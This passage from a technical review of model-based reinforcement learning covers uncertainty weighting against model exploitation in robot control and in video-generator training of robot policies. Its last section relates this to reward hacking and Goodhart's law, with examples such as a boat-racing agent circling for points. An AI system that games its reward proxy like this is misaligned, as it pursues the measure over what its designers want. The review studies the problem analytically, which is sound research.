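WIMLE's lead is largest halfway through training, so its main advantage is that it learns faster. It also solved 8 of the 14 HumanoidBench tasks, while its strongest competitors, SimbaV2 and BRO, solved 5 and 4.

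These results are weak evidence about the effect of weighting because WIMLE differs from its competitors in several other ways, including its dynamics models and critic. Plain SAC scored 0.326 on the DeepMind Control Suite after a million steps, while BRO and SimbaV2 reached about 0.85 without a dynamics model. Better networks and critics can therefore account for most of the difference in score between SAC and WIMLE.

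Aghabozorgi and colleagues also tuned WIMLE's rollout length for each task. They used a single step on six of the 16 DeepMind Control tasks and ten steps on most of HumanoidBench. For the other methods, they used published results where these existed. They note that longer rollouts can still slightly reduce performance on easy tasks, so the weights don't remove the need to tune rollout length.

### Weighting alone in MEEE

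MEEE extends MBPO with confidence weights in training and a bonus for model disagreement when the agent acts in the real environment. Yao and colleagues tested the full method and each part alone on four robots, with four seeds. The full method clearly beat MBPO and SAC on three of the robots. On Walker2d, it performed as well after 200,000 real steps as SAC did after 2 million. On HalfCheetah, it performed about as well as MBPO.

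Weighting alone did well on Ant and Walker2d but poorly on Humanoid. The exploration bonus alone matched the full MEEE method on Humanoid but did worse than plain MBPO on Walker2d. The weights therefore probably explain most of MEEE's gain on Walker2d.

Yao and colleagues conclude that weighting helps most where the models' errors are severe, and that Humanoid mainly requires exploration. But they didn't measure those errors, which are unlikely to be smallest for Humanoid, the most complex of the four robots. Another possible explanation is that almost all of Humanoid's imagined transitions have the same weight, so the better ones count no more than the rest. MEEE's weights are already close to their minimum at a variance of 0.25, so this would happen if the models disagree at least that much about nearly everything Humanoid does. A record of the weights during training would show whether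 this happened.

Four runs are also too few to detect moderate differences on tasks where results vary widely. In the ReW-PE-SAC experiments, returns on Walker2d without weights had a standard deviation of 2,265. With that much variation, the average of four runs would have a standard error of about 1,130, more than a fifth of a good agent's return.

### Learned weights on six robots

Huang and colleagues provide the fullest comparison. They ran ReW-PE-SAC, which learns its weights from their effect on real data, for 200,000 real steps with eight seeds per task, and compared it with the same algorithm without weights. The table gives average returns and standard deviations. The last column gives each difference divided by its standard error, assuming the standard deviations describe variation between the eight runs. Values between −2 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

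| Task | Without weights | With weights | MBPO | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,034 ± 1,481 | 4,614 ± 931 | 4,333 | 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,854 ± 103 | 9,780 ± 547 | 10,759 | −10.6 |
| Hopper | 2,203 ± 364 | 2,824 ± 160 | 3,280 | 4.4 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,437 ± 491 | 11,756 ± 11,152 | 2,950 | 2.6 |
| Swimmer | 27 ± 25 | 82 ± 33 | 26 | 3.7 |
| Walker2d | 2,674 ± 2,265 | 4,962 ± 458 | 4,155 | 2.8 |

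Weighting raised the average return on five of the six tasks, although the gain on Ant is too small to rule out chance. On HalfCheetah, weighting lowered the return by 17%, the largest difference relative to the variation between runs. MEEE had no clear advantage there either. Yao and colleagues suggest that this robot is simple enough for plain MBPO to handle well. If the model's predictions are already good, low weights mostly slow down learning from them.

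On SlimHumanoid, weighting multiplied the average return by eight, but the standard deviation is almost as large as the average. Some runs must have done far better than others, so the average is a poor guide to how a single run would do. SAC averaged 29,123 on this task after a million steps, so returns can get high enough that a few very successful runs could have raised the average.

The comparison with MBPO makes the gains look smaller. On Walker2d, the unweighted algorithm scored 1,481 points lower than MBPO, which also has no weights. Weighting added 2,288 points, but about two thirds of that gain just brought the algorithm up to MBPO's level. On Hopper, the algorithm scored lower than MBPO even with weights.

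Huang and colleagues also lowered the quality of the dynamics models on Ant by cutting their hidden layers from four to two. Returns dropped sharply without weights but stayed roughly the same with them. The weights therefore helped more when the models were worse, which is stronger evidence than a higher return alone. On Swimmer, weighting kept the critic's loss on real data low. Without it, the loss rose sharply after about 70,000 steps, just as the agent's returns began to fall.

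These results may not apply to the fixed formulas of WIMLE and MEEE, because the weight network also learns from real transitions. Huang and colleagues also gave the agent the true reward function, so only the predicted states could be wrong.

### When the model itself is the problem

All of these comparisons started from a model good enough to be useful. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil studied cases where the model isn't. In earlier work, they found that adding any amount of imagined data to SAC made it collapse on the seven DeepMind Control tasks where MBPO fails. They used single-step rollouts to rule out errors that build up over longer ones.

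They traced the first fault on humanoid-stand, in which a simulated human figure must stand up. Rewards in this suite lie between 0 and 1. MBPO's networks predict the reward along with the change in every state dimension, and outputs on a larger scale dominate the training loss. The networks therefore barely learned the reward and predicted rewards near zero even where the real ones were much higher. Since 95% of the training data were imagined, these predictions outweighed the real rewards. In earlier tests, some critics had produced values around −100 million. Layer normalisation prevented such extremes, but many critics still settled near zero.

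Rescaling the rewards and states separately fixed the reward predictions, but the agent still did worse than SAC. The networks' predicted variances were much higher on humanoid-stand than on Walker2d, where MBPO works well. The variances fell sharply when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained the networks to predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current state.

They then tested the two changes separately and together on all seven tasks, with three seeds each. Rescaling alone brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone left performance close to random. With both changes, the agent learned well on five tasks (three with the humanoid and two with a four-legged robot). In the main comparison, which used six seeds, it beat SAC on all five. It also matched MBPO's results on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the older benchmark on which MBPO had done well.

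The two remaining tasks used a hopping robot with touch sensors, whose readings change abruptly when the foot meets the ground. Gaussian predictions handle such abrupt changes badly. Without the sensor readings, the repaired agent matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested whether filters could compensate for a faulty model. They ran M2AC, which keeps the transitions with the least disagreement, and MACURA, which rejects those above a threshold. Both failed on humanoid-stand with MBPO's original model and recovered when the model was repaired.

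Disagreement was little help because all the ensemble members had the same badly scaled reward targets and made similar mistakes. Suppose the true reward is 0.8 and five members predict 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The error is 0.78, but the standard deviation is only 0.006. M2AC's small reward penalty further lowers a reward that is already too low.

*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, disagreement is a good guide to a model's errors if the model has enough capacity. The humanoid-stand results show that capacity alone is not enough, because networks of the same size learned the reward well once the reward was scaled correctly.

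However, this was a weak test of the filters. M2AC always kept half of the transitions, however bad they all were. MACURA's threshold was five times the average 95th percentile of first-step disagreement. With one-step rollouts, every transition is a first step, so MACURA would normally accept at least 95% of them. The experiment covered only one task, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not tune either method for it. A much stricter filter might have prevented the collapse by rejecting nearly all the imagined data, but the agent would then have been nearly the same as SAC.

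The experiments did not include confidence weights, but these would probably have failed too. Based on the reward alone, WIMLE's formula would give the example transition a weight of 0.99. Even if high disagreement about the state lowered every imagined weight to 0.5, the real data's share of the total weight would rise only from 5% to 9.5%. With real rewards of 0.8 and imagined rewards of 0.02, the average reward in training would rise from 0.06 to 0.09.

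### Weights against filters and penalties

After a million steps on Humanoid-run, WIMLE scored 0.561, while Infoprop, a method that stops rollouts when they have lost too much information, scored 0.077. This gap may reflect differences between the models as well as the choice between weighting and truncation. Humanoid-run is one of the five tasks that the repair fixed. Infoprop builds on MBPO, while WIMLE predicts the next state directly and has separate output layers for states and rewards, so WIMLE may have avoided the faults that made MBPO fail. On the OpenAI Gym version of Humanoid, where MBPO's usual model works, Aghabozorgi and colleagues report only that WIMLE matched or exceeded Infoprop, with four seeds.

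Li, Chen and colleagues compared weights and penalties fairly, using the same dynamics model and policy training for both. They trained LOGO, their offline method for teams of agents, once with weighted sampling and once with a reward penalty. Each simulated robot had several agents controlling different joints, and the recorded data were of medium quality. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

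| Robot | Weighted sampling | Reward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,302 ± 189 | 1,133 ± 166 |
| Ant | 1,436 ± 6 | 1,245 ± 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,805 ± 56 | 2,539 ± 74 |

Weighted sampling scored 10% to 15% higher than the penalty, although the intervals for Hopper overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty doing further damage when the model already underestimates the reward, as MBPO's did on humanoid-stand. But the result depends on the size of the penalty, which they don't state, and a smaller one might have scored as well as weighting. They also didn't test LOGO without either safeguard, so weighting may have improved the scores or only lowered them less than the penalty did. LOGO's policy training also protects against errors by lowering the critic's values for unfamiliar actions and keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

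LOGO's other results are hard to attribute to its weights. It had the best average in 28 of 32 combinations of task and data, though often by less than the margin of error. It was also less affected by long rollouts than four other model-based methods. When rollouts were lengthened from 10 to 20 steps in one test, LOGO's score rose from 18.46 to 18.57, while MOReL's fell from 18.02 to 17.23. Li, Chen and colleagues credit the weights, but LOGO also predicted one-step rewards much more accurately, with an error of 0.005 compared with 0.132 for MOReL.

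*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two uses of uncertainty on the same model: subtracting a penalty for it, and a filter that cuts rollouts short when it is too high. On a Hopper dataset from a partly trained policy, the full method, which uses both, scored 107.0. It scored 93.5 without the filter and 69.3 without the penalty, so the penalty mattered more. Scores without the penalty also varied widely (±21.1).

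None of these studies compares weights, filters and penalties on one model. The weighting experiments were also all in simulation, whereas truncated rollouts have helped train a real robot. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small self-balancing unicycle robot that used Infoprop to learn to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, it clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model.

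### Measuring exploitation directly

Higher returns don't prove that weighting reduced model exploitation. Weights can also raise returns by making the critic's updates less noisy or by making the agent rely less on imagined data in general. A more direct measure is the difference between a policy's return in the dynamics model, *Ĵ*(π), and its return in the environment, *J*(π):

$$\text{gap}(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

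Frauenknecht and colleagues define model exploitation in these terms. To test weighting, a researcher could train one policy with disagreement weights and another with all weights set to 1, run both in the model and in the environment from the same starting states, and compare their gaps. The test would be cleanest offline, because both policies would use the same model. Online, the two agents would collect different data, so their models would soon differ.

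Measuring the gap for a policy that never trained in the model, such as the one that collected the data, would help to interpret the result. If that gap is just as large, the cause is ordinary model error and not exploitation. Measuring the real return would also help, because a small gap alone does not mean that a method works. A robot that stands still and earns 5 in both the model and the environment has a gap of zero. By contrast, suppose the model predicts a return of 100 for a policy trained without weighting, which earns 40 in the environment, and 70 for a policy trained with weighting, which earns 65. Weighting has then reduced the gap from 60 to 5 and raised the real return by 25.

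A few papers on other methods report this kind of measurement. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and real returns for an agent that plans its actions with a learned model. The task was to swing up a two-part pendulum, with three seeds and ten test episodes per seed. The differences were small, which the paper attributes to short planning horizons and replanning at every step. The agent used no confidence weights, and the paper warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

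Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, mainly used disagreement to shorten rollouts while training the dynamics model, which cut the number of rollout steps by 72% on a four-legged robot. They also trained policies in the finished model with a MOPO-style reward penalty, and the gap between imagined returns and returns in the simulator shrank as the penalty increased. This is direct evidence that a penalty based on disagreement can reduce exploitation of the model, though only from one type of robot.

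The papers on WIMLE, MEEE, ReW-PE-SAC and LOGO don't report the gap with and without weights. MEEE may have had little exploitation to prevent, because it builds on MBPO, and Janner and colleagues found that MBPO's model tended to underestimate the real return. Weighting may therefore have improved MEEE's results on Ant and Walker2d mainly by reducing noise.

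## Robot policies trained inside video-generating models

Most of the agents described so far receive the robot's state as a short list of numbers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began to train vision-language-action (VLA) policies in imagination. These are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", and output robot actions. A VLA policy first learns by imitating demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can then improve it. To limit use of the physical robot, the reinforcement learning takes place inside a video generator that acts as the dynamics model.

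One such system is HaWMPO, short for hallucination-aware world model-based policy optimisation (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its policy generates eight actions at a time. The video generator uses these actions, a fixed reference image and the four latest frames to produce the next eight frames. The policy then selects its next eight actions based on those frames. A separate reward model uses the generated frames to predict whether the robot has completed the task.

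### How false video becomes false success

Suppose the gripper closes just beside a banana, but the generated video shows the banana rising with it. The reward model classifies the video as a successful grasp and returns a reward of 1, so training makes the missed grasp more likely. This can happen even if the reward model judges the video correctly, because the error is in the video.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, use the term "hallucination" for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. They say it gets worse because errors compound as the generator reuses its own frames, and because the policy's actions become less like those in the generator's training data as the policy improves. During their training runs, the success rate inside the generator could keep rising while the real success rate lagged behind, which is the usual sign of model exploitation.

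An ensemble would take a lot of memory and compute here. HaWMPO and WoVR each use a generator with about 5 billion parameters, so seven copies, as in WIMLE, would have about 35 billion. WoVR's generator produces 23 frames per second. If it had to make 28 predictions for every step, as WIMLE does, it would produce less than one frame per second on the same hardware. The method in *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) draws several videos from a single generator, which avoids training copies but still requires generating the extra videos.

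### Predicting which clips are unreliable

Training a small network to predict the generator's errors takes less computation. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) attached such a network to the generator's internal layers. For each small part of the video, it estimates the probability *q* that the error is below a chosen threshold. One of their training losses is (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the error was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. If parts of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, this loss is lowest on average at *q* = 0.7, so training pushes the estimates towards the true frequencies. They tested how well the estimates matched the real errors, including in unfamiliar scenes with a real robot arm, but did not use the estimates to train a policy.

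HaWMPO does use its score in training. To create training examples, Chen and colleagues fed recorded actions into the generator and compared each eight-frame clip with what the camera had recorded. They measured how well the clip matched the recording in content, depth and motion, and also rated its image quality. After rescaling each measure *q_m* to lie between 0 and 1, they defined the clip's unreliability as

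$$h^*=1-\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}q_m$$

A clip with measures of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8 has an unreliability of 0.25. A network learns to predict this number from the clip, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It needs the real future only during training, so it can score imagined clips that have no recording.

Because the targets come from real outcomes, the network can learn to recognise errors that all the members of an ensemble would share. However, it can also learn to treat chance variation as error. If an object might either slip or stay in the gripper, the recording shows only one of these outcomes, and a clip that shows the other gets a high unreliability target even though that outcome was also possible.

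Chen and colleagues tested the network on 50 clips from 50 trajectories in LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Human annotators judged 18 of the clips to be hallucinated. The network scored a randomly chosen hallucinated clip higher than a randomly chosen one without hallucinations about 94% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 99%. The measures of content, depth and motion each reached 89% to 91%, but they require the real future.

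Image quality alone reached only 31%, which is worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the sound ones. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the training target. The test also provides little evidence about clips from a policy that has learned to exploit the generator, where the score matters most.

### Scaling the reward instead of the loss

HaWMPO multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as the unreliability rises:

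$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

*R* is the reward model's average reward for the clip, *H* is the predicted unreliability, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.3, the reward for a success with *H* = 0.9 falls from 1 to 0.73. The reward for a failure stays 0 for any *H*. A loss weight would instead reduce the influence of both doubtful successes and doubtful failures, and a subtracted penalty would give doubtful failures a negative reward.

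The effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses the reward. HaWMPO has no critic to supply a Bellman target for each action. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the policy several times on the same task and compares the results. The advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{\hat R_i-\mathrm{mean}(\hat R)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat R)}$$

where the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of rollouts. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

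Suppose a group has four rollouts of one clip each. Two appear to succeed, with unreliabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and two fail, also with 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.3, the scaled rewards are 0.97, 0.73, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.425 and their standard deviation is 0.50, so the apparent success with unreliability 0.9 has an advantage of (0.73 − 0.425)/0.50 = 0.61. The last column of the table shows the result of multiplying each rollout's loss by 1 − *H* instead, which is the same as multiplying its unscaled advantage by 1 − *H*.

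| Rollout | No correction | Scaled reward, α = 0.3 | Scaled reward, α = 1 | Weighted loss, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, *H* = 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 0.78 |
| Success, *H* = 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| Failure, *H* = 0.1 | −0.87 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.78 |
| Failure, *H* = 0.9 | −0.87 | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

With α = 1, the doubtful success has a reward of 0.1, which is below the group's mean of 0.25, so training discourages it. A positive loss weight could only shrink its influence. The two failures have equal advantages within every column except the last, so scaling the reward does not protect a good action that the generator wrongly shows failing.

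Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the correction. If both successes had an unreliability of 0.9, their rewards would both be 0.73 and the advantages would return to 0.87 and −0.87, the same as without the correction. Because the method compares clips within a group, it can't correct for unreliability that all the apparent successes share equally.

The opposite problem arises when every rollout in a group appears to succeed. The uncorrected rewards are then all equal, so the group would have no effect on training. Once the correction is applied, the unreliability scores alone determine the advantages, and α cancels out. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, but so do scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. A tiny error in the score can therefore have as much influence as a real difference in reliability. Such groups become more common as the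 policy improves.

### HaWMPO's results

Chen and colleagues trained policies on three LIBERO task suites. Each policy started from one demonstration per task and then had 200 steps of reinforcement learning. WMPO is an earlier method that trains in generated video without correcting for hallucination. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task suite | Imitation only | WMPO | WoVR with a fixed generator | HaWMPO, α = 0.3 |
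|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Object | 36.3 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Average | 48.7 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

The WoVR column has the same scores as HaWMPO without its unreliability network, so the last two columns show the effect of the correction. It raised the average by 2.8 points, nearly all from an 8.0-point gain on Spatial. The other differences are no larger than the changes in score during training. On Object, for example, the version without the correction scored 54.2% after 120 steps, above HaWMPO's 52.8%, and then fell to 49.6%.

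The best α depended on the suite. The score on Goal rose to 66.2% with α = 1, which Chen and colleagues attribute to more severe hallucination in that suite's rollouts, while α = 0.3 worked best on the other two suites. Policies improved most slowly with α = 0.1. Using the best α for each suite would raise the average to 65.2%, but choosing α from results on the same tasks makes the method look better than it would be on new tasks.

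Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a real G1 humanoid robot, with 20 trials per task. HaWMPO put a tissue in a box 17 times, compared with 16 for WoVR and 15 for imitation alone. It placed headphones on a stand 15 times, compared with 13 and 12. Overall success rates were 80.0% for HaWMPO, 72.5% for WoVR and 67.5% for imitation alone. HaWMPO's lead over WoVR was three successes in 40 trials, or 7.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 9.5, so it could easily be due to chance. They call the evidence preliminary.

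### Key frames and an updated generator

WoVR tries to keep the policy in situations where the generator is accurate, rather than scoring individual clips. It does this in two ways that resemble parts of MBPO. It starts some rollouts from recorded frames close to the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the generator doesn't have to produce everything leading up to that point. It also updates the generator once during training. In the LIBERO experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the first generator on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, improved the policy in imagination, and then collected 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy to retrain the generator.

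On Spatial and Object, the full method averaged 82.5%, compared with 50.0% for imitation alone. Without the key frames, it averaged 79.7%. When all 2,500 trajectories came from the original policy, it averaged 77.5%, which was still most of the improvement over imitation. Including data from the improved policy therefore added 5 points without increasing the total amount of data.

On the three suites that Chen and colleagues used, the WoVR paper reports an average of 80.8% for the full method, far above HaWMPO's 63.7%. Without the generator update, Jiang and colleagues still reached about 76% on Object, where Chen and colleagues' version of WoVR reached 49.6%, so the training set-ups must differ in more than the generator update. HaWMPO's small lead is therefore over a much weaker version of WoVR than the one in the original paper. Chen and colleagues expect their correction to work equally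 well with an updated generator but did not test the combination.

WoVR's evidence from real robots is stronger. Jiang and colleagues ran 30 trials on each of three tasks per robot. On a Franka arm, the success rate rose from 51.1% with imitation to 80.0% with WoVR, while WMPO reached 64.5%. On a less precise Piper arm, the rate rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, and WMPO reached 18.9%.

A successor, *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), starts rollouts from recorded frames at the beginning of every stage of a task. Across six real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, it raised the average success rate from 39.2% to 55.8%. Zhou and colleagues also trained a robot to pack a phone, a four-stage task of about 700 control steps. Video generated from the start of the task increasingly overestimated the robot's success rate in later stages, while video started at each stage stayed closer to reality. Packing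 succeeded in 30% of 20 trials after imitation, 50% with a single key frame, and 75% with equal practice on all four stages.

Much of the benefit came from practising the last stage more often, so shorter rollouts can't be the whole explanation. When Zhou and colleagues kept the stage starts but practised each stage only as often as full rollouts reached it, success fell to 20%. The robot completed the last stage in 4 of 18 attempts, compared with 15 of 16 when it had practised every stage equally.

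The way a policy explores also affects how reliable the generated video is. Adding independent random noise to every action makes the robot's movements jittery, which worsens the generator's predictions. WoVR+ instead adds the same noise to a group of consecutive actions. On a simulated task with a bottle, this raised the success rate after training from 77% to 93%.

### Disagreement on real robots

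Ensembles remain practical when the model predicts something smaller than video. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a real four-legged robot, from about an hour of recorded movement. Their model, an early version of RWM-U, predicts quantities such as joint positions and velocities. The method multiplies the disagreement among the model's five members by λ and subtracts the result from the reward.

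They varied λ using data from an expert walking policy. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in imagination but collided or failed to walk when tested. At 2 or above, it often stood still or barely moved. A value of 1 gave steady progress in imagination and the best performance when tested. In a separate experiment, they took the policy trained on the real recordings and ran it on the robot.

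The right λ depends on how disagreement is measured. The paper's formula uses the variance, but Singh found that the released code for RWM-U uses the standard deviation, and the first author confirmed that this was intended. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the code's penalty is ten times as large as the formula's at the same λ.

For robots that work from camera images, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one latent world model and added an ensemble of smaller networks that predict the next latent state, rather than copying the whole model. Their system, UNISafe, treats high disagreement among these networks as a failure. It learns a backup policy in imagination and switches to it when another controller proposes an action that could make a failure unavoidable. They tested it on a real Franka arm,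 including while a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga.

In one of UNISafe's simulated examples, a car drives into an area missing from the training data, and the model predicts that it will jump to a safe place. The predicted end state resembles the training data, so checking that state alone would miss the error. UNISafe therefore measures disagreement about the transition, using the action and the state before the jump.

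UNISafe sets its threshold from held-out recordings so that familiar transitions stay below it with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that dangerous transitions will exceed the threshold. Ensembles of this kind can also miss a change in physics, as Khan and Šiljak found with a different ensemble in their slippery-floor test.

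## Model exploitation and reward hacking as one problem

A learned dynamics model is a measurable proxy for how well a policy will do in the environment. A reward function can also be a proxy. In one boat-racing video game, an agent that earned points for power-ups circled to collect them instead of following the course, a failure researchers call reward hacking. Model exploitation and reward hacking are both instances of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

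### Lucky errors and failed extrapolation

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways a proxy can fail under optimisation, and two of them apply directly to dynamics models. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the option with the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score, as in the earlier example of five equally good actions. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a score of 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, which is still better than the expected value of 0 from choosing at random.

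In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design range, so its readings stop predicting storm damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

Disagreement mainly detects extremal errors, since it tends to be high where data are scarce, but it misses errors that all the members share. A lucky error inside the data often comes from the data, such as a recorded reward that was high by chance, and most members then learn the same error. If the error comes from the randomness of training, disagreement shows roughly how large such errors are, but not whether a particular one makes an outcome look better than it is.

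Knowing the typical size of the errors still helps. *Embedded Agency* suggests Bayes' rule as the remedy for regressional Goodhart, which here means shrinking noisy scores towards the average. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.0, so the second option is the better choice. A reward penalty has a similar effect, but a confidence weight leaves the first option's target at 3.

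The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the distribution of the largest errors determines which form applies, and that long tails favour the strong form. A few extremely optimistic predictions may therefore matter more than many small mistakes.

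### Policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies. With *J* again standing for the return in the environment and *Ĵ* for the return in the model, the model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

Both sides use the same rewards and differ only in their transitions. By this definition, a wrongly predicted reward, like the one that made MBPO fail on humanoid-stand, is a flaw in the reward function, not in the model.

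In a version of an example in the paper, a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright and nothing after a fall. In the environment, gait A never causes a fall and gait B causes one with a probability of 1% per step, but the model swaps these probabilities. With a discount factor of 10/11, the expected return is 11 for a gait that never causes a fall and 10 for the other. An agent that trains in the model therefore chooses B, expecting a return of 11 but getting 10 on average.

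The definition follows one for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The paper keeps the environment fixed and calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms together, although it is truly worth less, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

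That second proxy is safe only while the robot's choices are deterministic. If the robot cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing, its policy is worth 0.5 under both reward functions. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 under the true reward but 0 under the proxy, so the proxy reverses the true order of the two policies.

### Why a rich set of policies contains an inversion

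Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies allows every small change in the action probabilities, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Their proof relies on a policy's return being linear in the rewards. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses an argument based on gradients instead.

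1. With finitely many states and actions, a policy is a list of probabilities, and its return is a ratio of two polynomials in them. The return therefore changes smoothly with the policy.
2. At any policy, the gradient of *J* is the direction of change that raises the real return fastest, and the gradient of *Ĵ* does the same for the model's return.
3. If the gradients point in different directions, some change raises *J* and lowers *Ĵ*. With gradients of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the change *v* = (1, −2) has a dot product of 1 with the first and −1 with the second. Going from π − 0.01*v* to π + 0.01*v* raises the real return by about 0.02 and lowers the model's return by about 0.02, so these two policies are in opposite orders.
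4. If the gradients point the same way throughout some region, they must do so everywhere, because the values of such a ratio in a small region determine it everywhere else. Any change that raises *J* then also raises *Ĵ*, and the model ranks all policies correctly.

An imperfect model is therefore exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same return. This holds even when the policies are limited to those within a fixed margin of the best, or to those that are almost deterministic. The same argument covers reward functions, so the theorem by Skalse and colleagues is a special case. Neither proof extends to continuous states, which most of the simulated robots in the weighting experiments have.

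### Rewriting exploitation as reward hacking

Every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking in the real environment. Suppose policy π is truly better than π′, but the model ranks π′ higher. A new reward can be defined for each state-action pair as the discounted number of times π′ visits it in the real environment, minus the same count for π. If the counts for two pairs are 3 and 1 under π, and 1 and 3 under π′, the new rewards are −2 and 2. Policy π then scores −4 and π′ scores 4, which reverses their true order.

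The link is weaker than it sounds because the construction uses the wrong model only to pick the two policies, and it would work for any two policies with different true returns. The new reward function also may not rank other policies as the model does. The identity behind MOPO's bound connects the two problems more closely, since it expresses the model's errors as a correction to the reward at each step. But that correction depends on the policy, so it doesn't yield one reward function for all policies.

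Reward hacking cannot always be rewritten as model exploitation, because a wrong reward function can favour any behaviour, while a wrong transition model only changes where actions lead. Suppose the true reward is 1 for action 1 in every state, but the proxy reward is 1 for action 2 instead. Always choosing action 1 is better under the true reward, but the proxy ranks always choosing action 2 higher. No error in the transition model could reverse the ranking this way, because the true reward doesn't depend on the state.

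### When the agent has only a few policies

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues found that every reward function has a safe proxy, which ranks the policies somewhat differently but reverses no pair. One way to find such a proxy is to gradually change the reward function into its negative and stop at the first tie. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so no pair has been reversed at that point. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that rules out cases where all the policies tie at once.

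Transition models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives no reward, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so in only one state. However the agent moves between states, the third policy's return lies between those of the other two. The three policies therefore have the same ranking under every model, so no model changes the ranking without reversing a pair.

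The paper concludes that exploitation persists in finite policy sets, but no model of the task in its counterexample is exploitable. The counterexample shows only that the existence theorem for rewards doesn't carry over to models. Whether some other condition would guarantee a safe but different model is an open question.

### The safe horizon

Since inversions are nearly unavoidable, the paper also asks how large they can be. It calls a model ε-exploitable if two policies are in opposite orders and both differences in return are larger than ε. Let δ be the model's largest error over all states and actions, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no inversion larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

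$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so *H* = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. This corresponds to a discount factor of 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91.

The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far a policy's return in the model can be from its real return. Writing *h* for the effective horizon, the tightest version of this limit is

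$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

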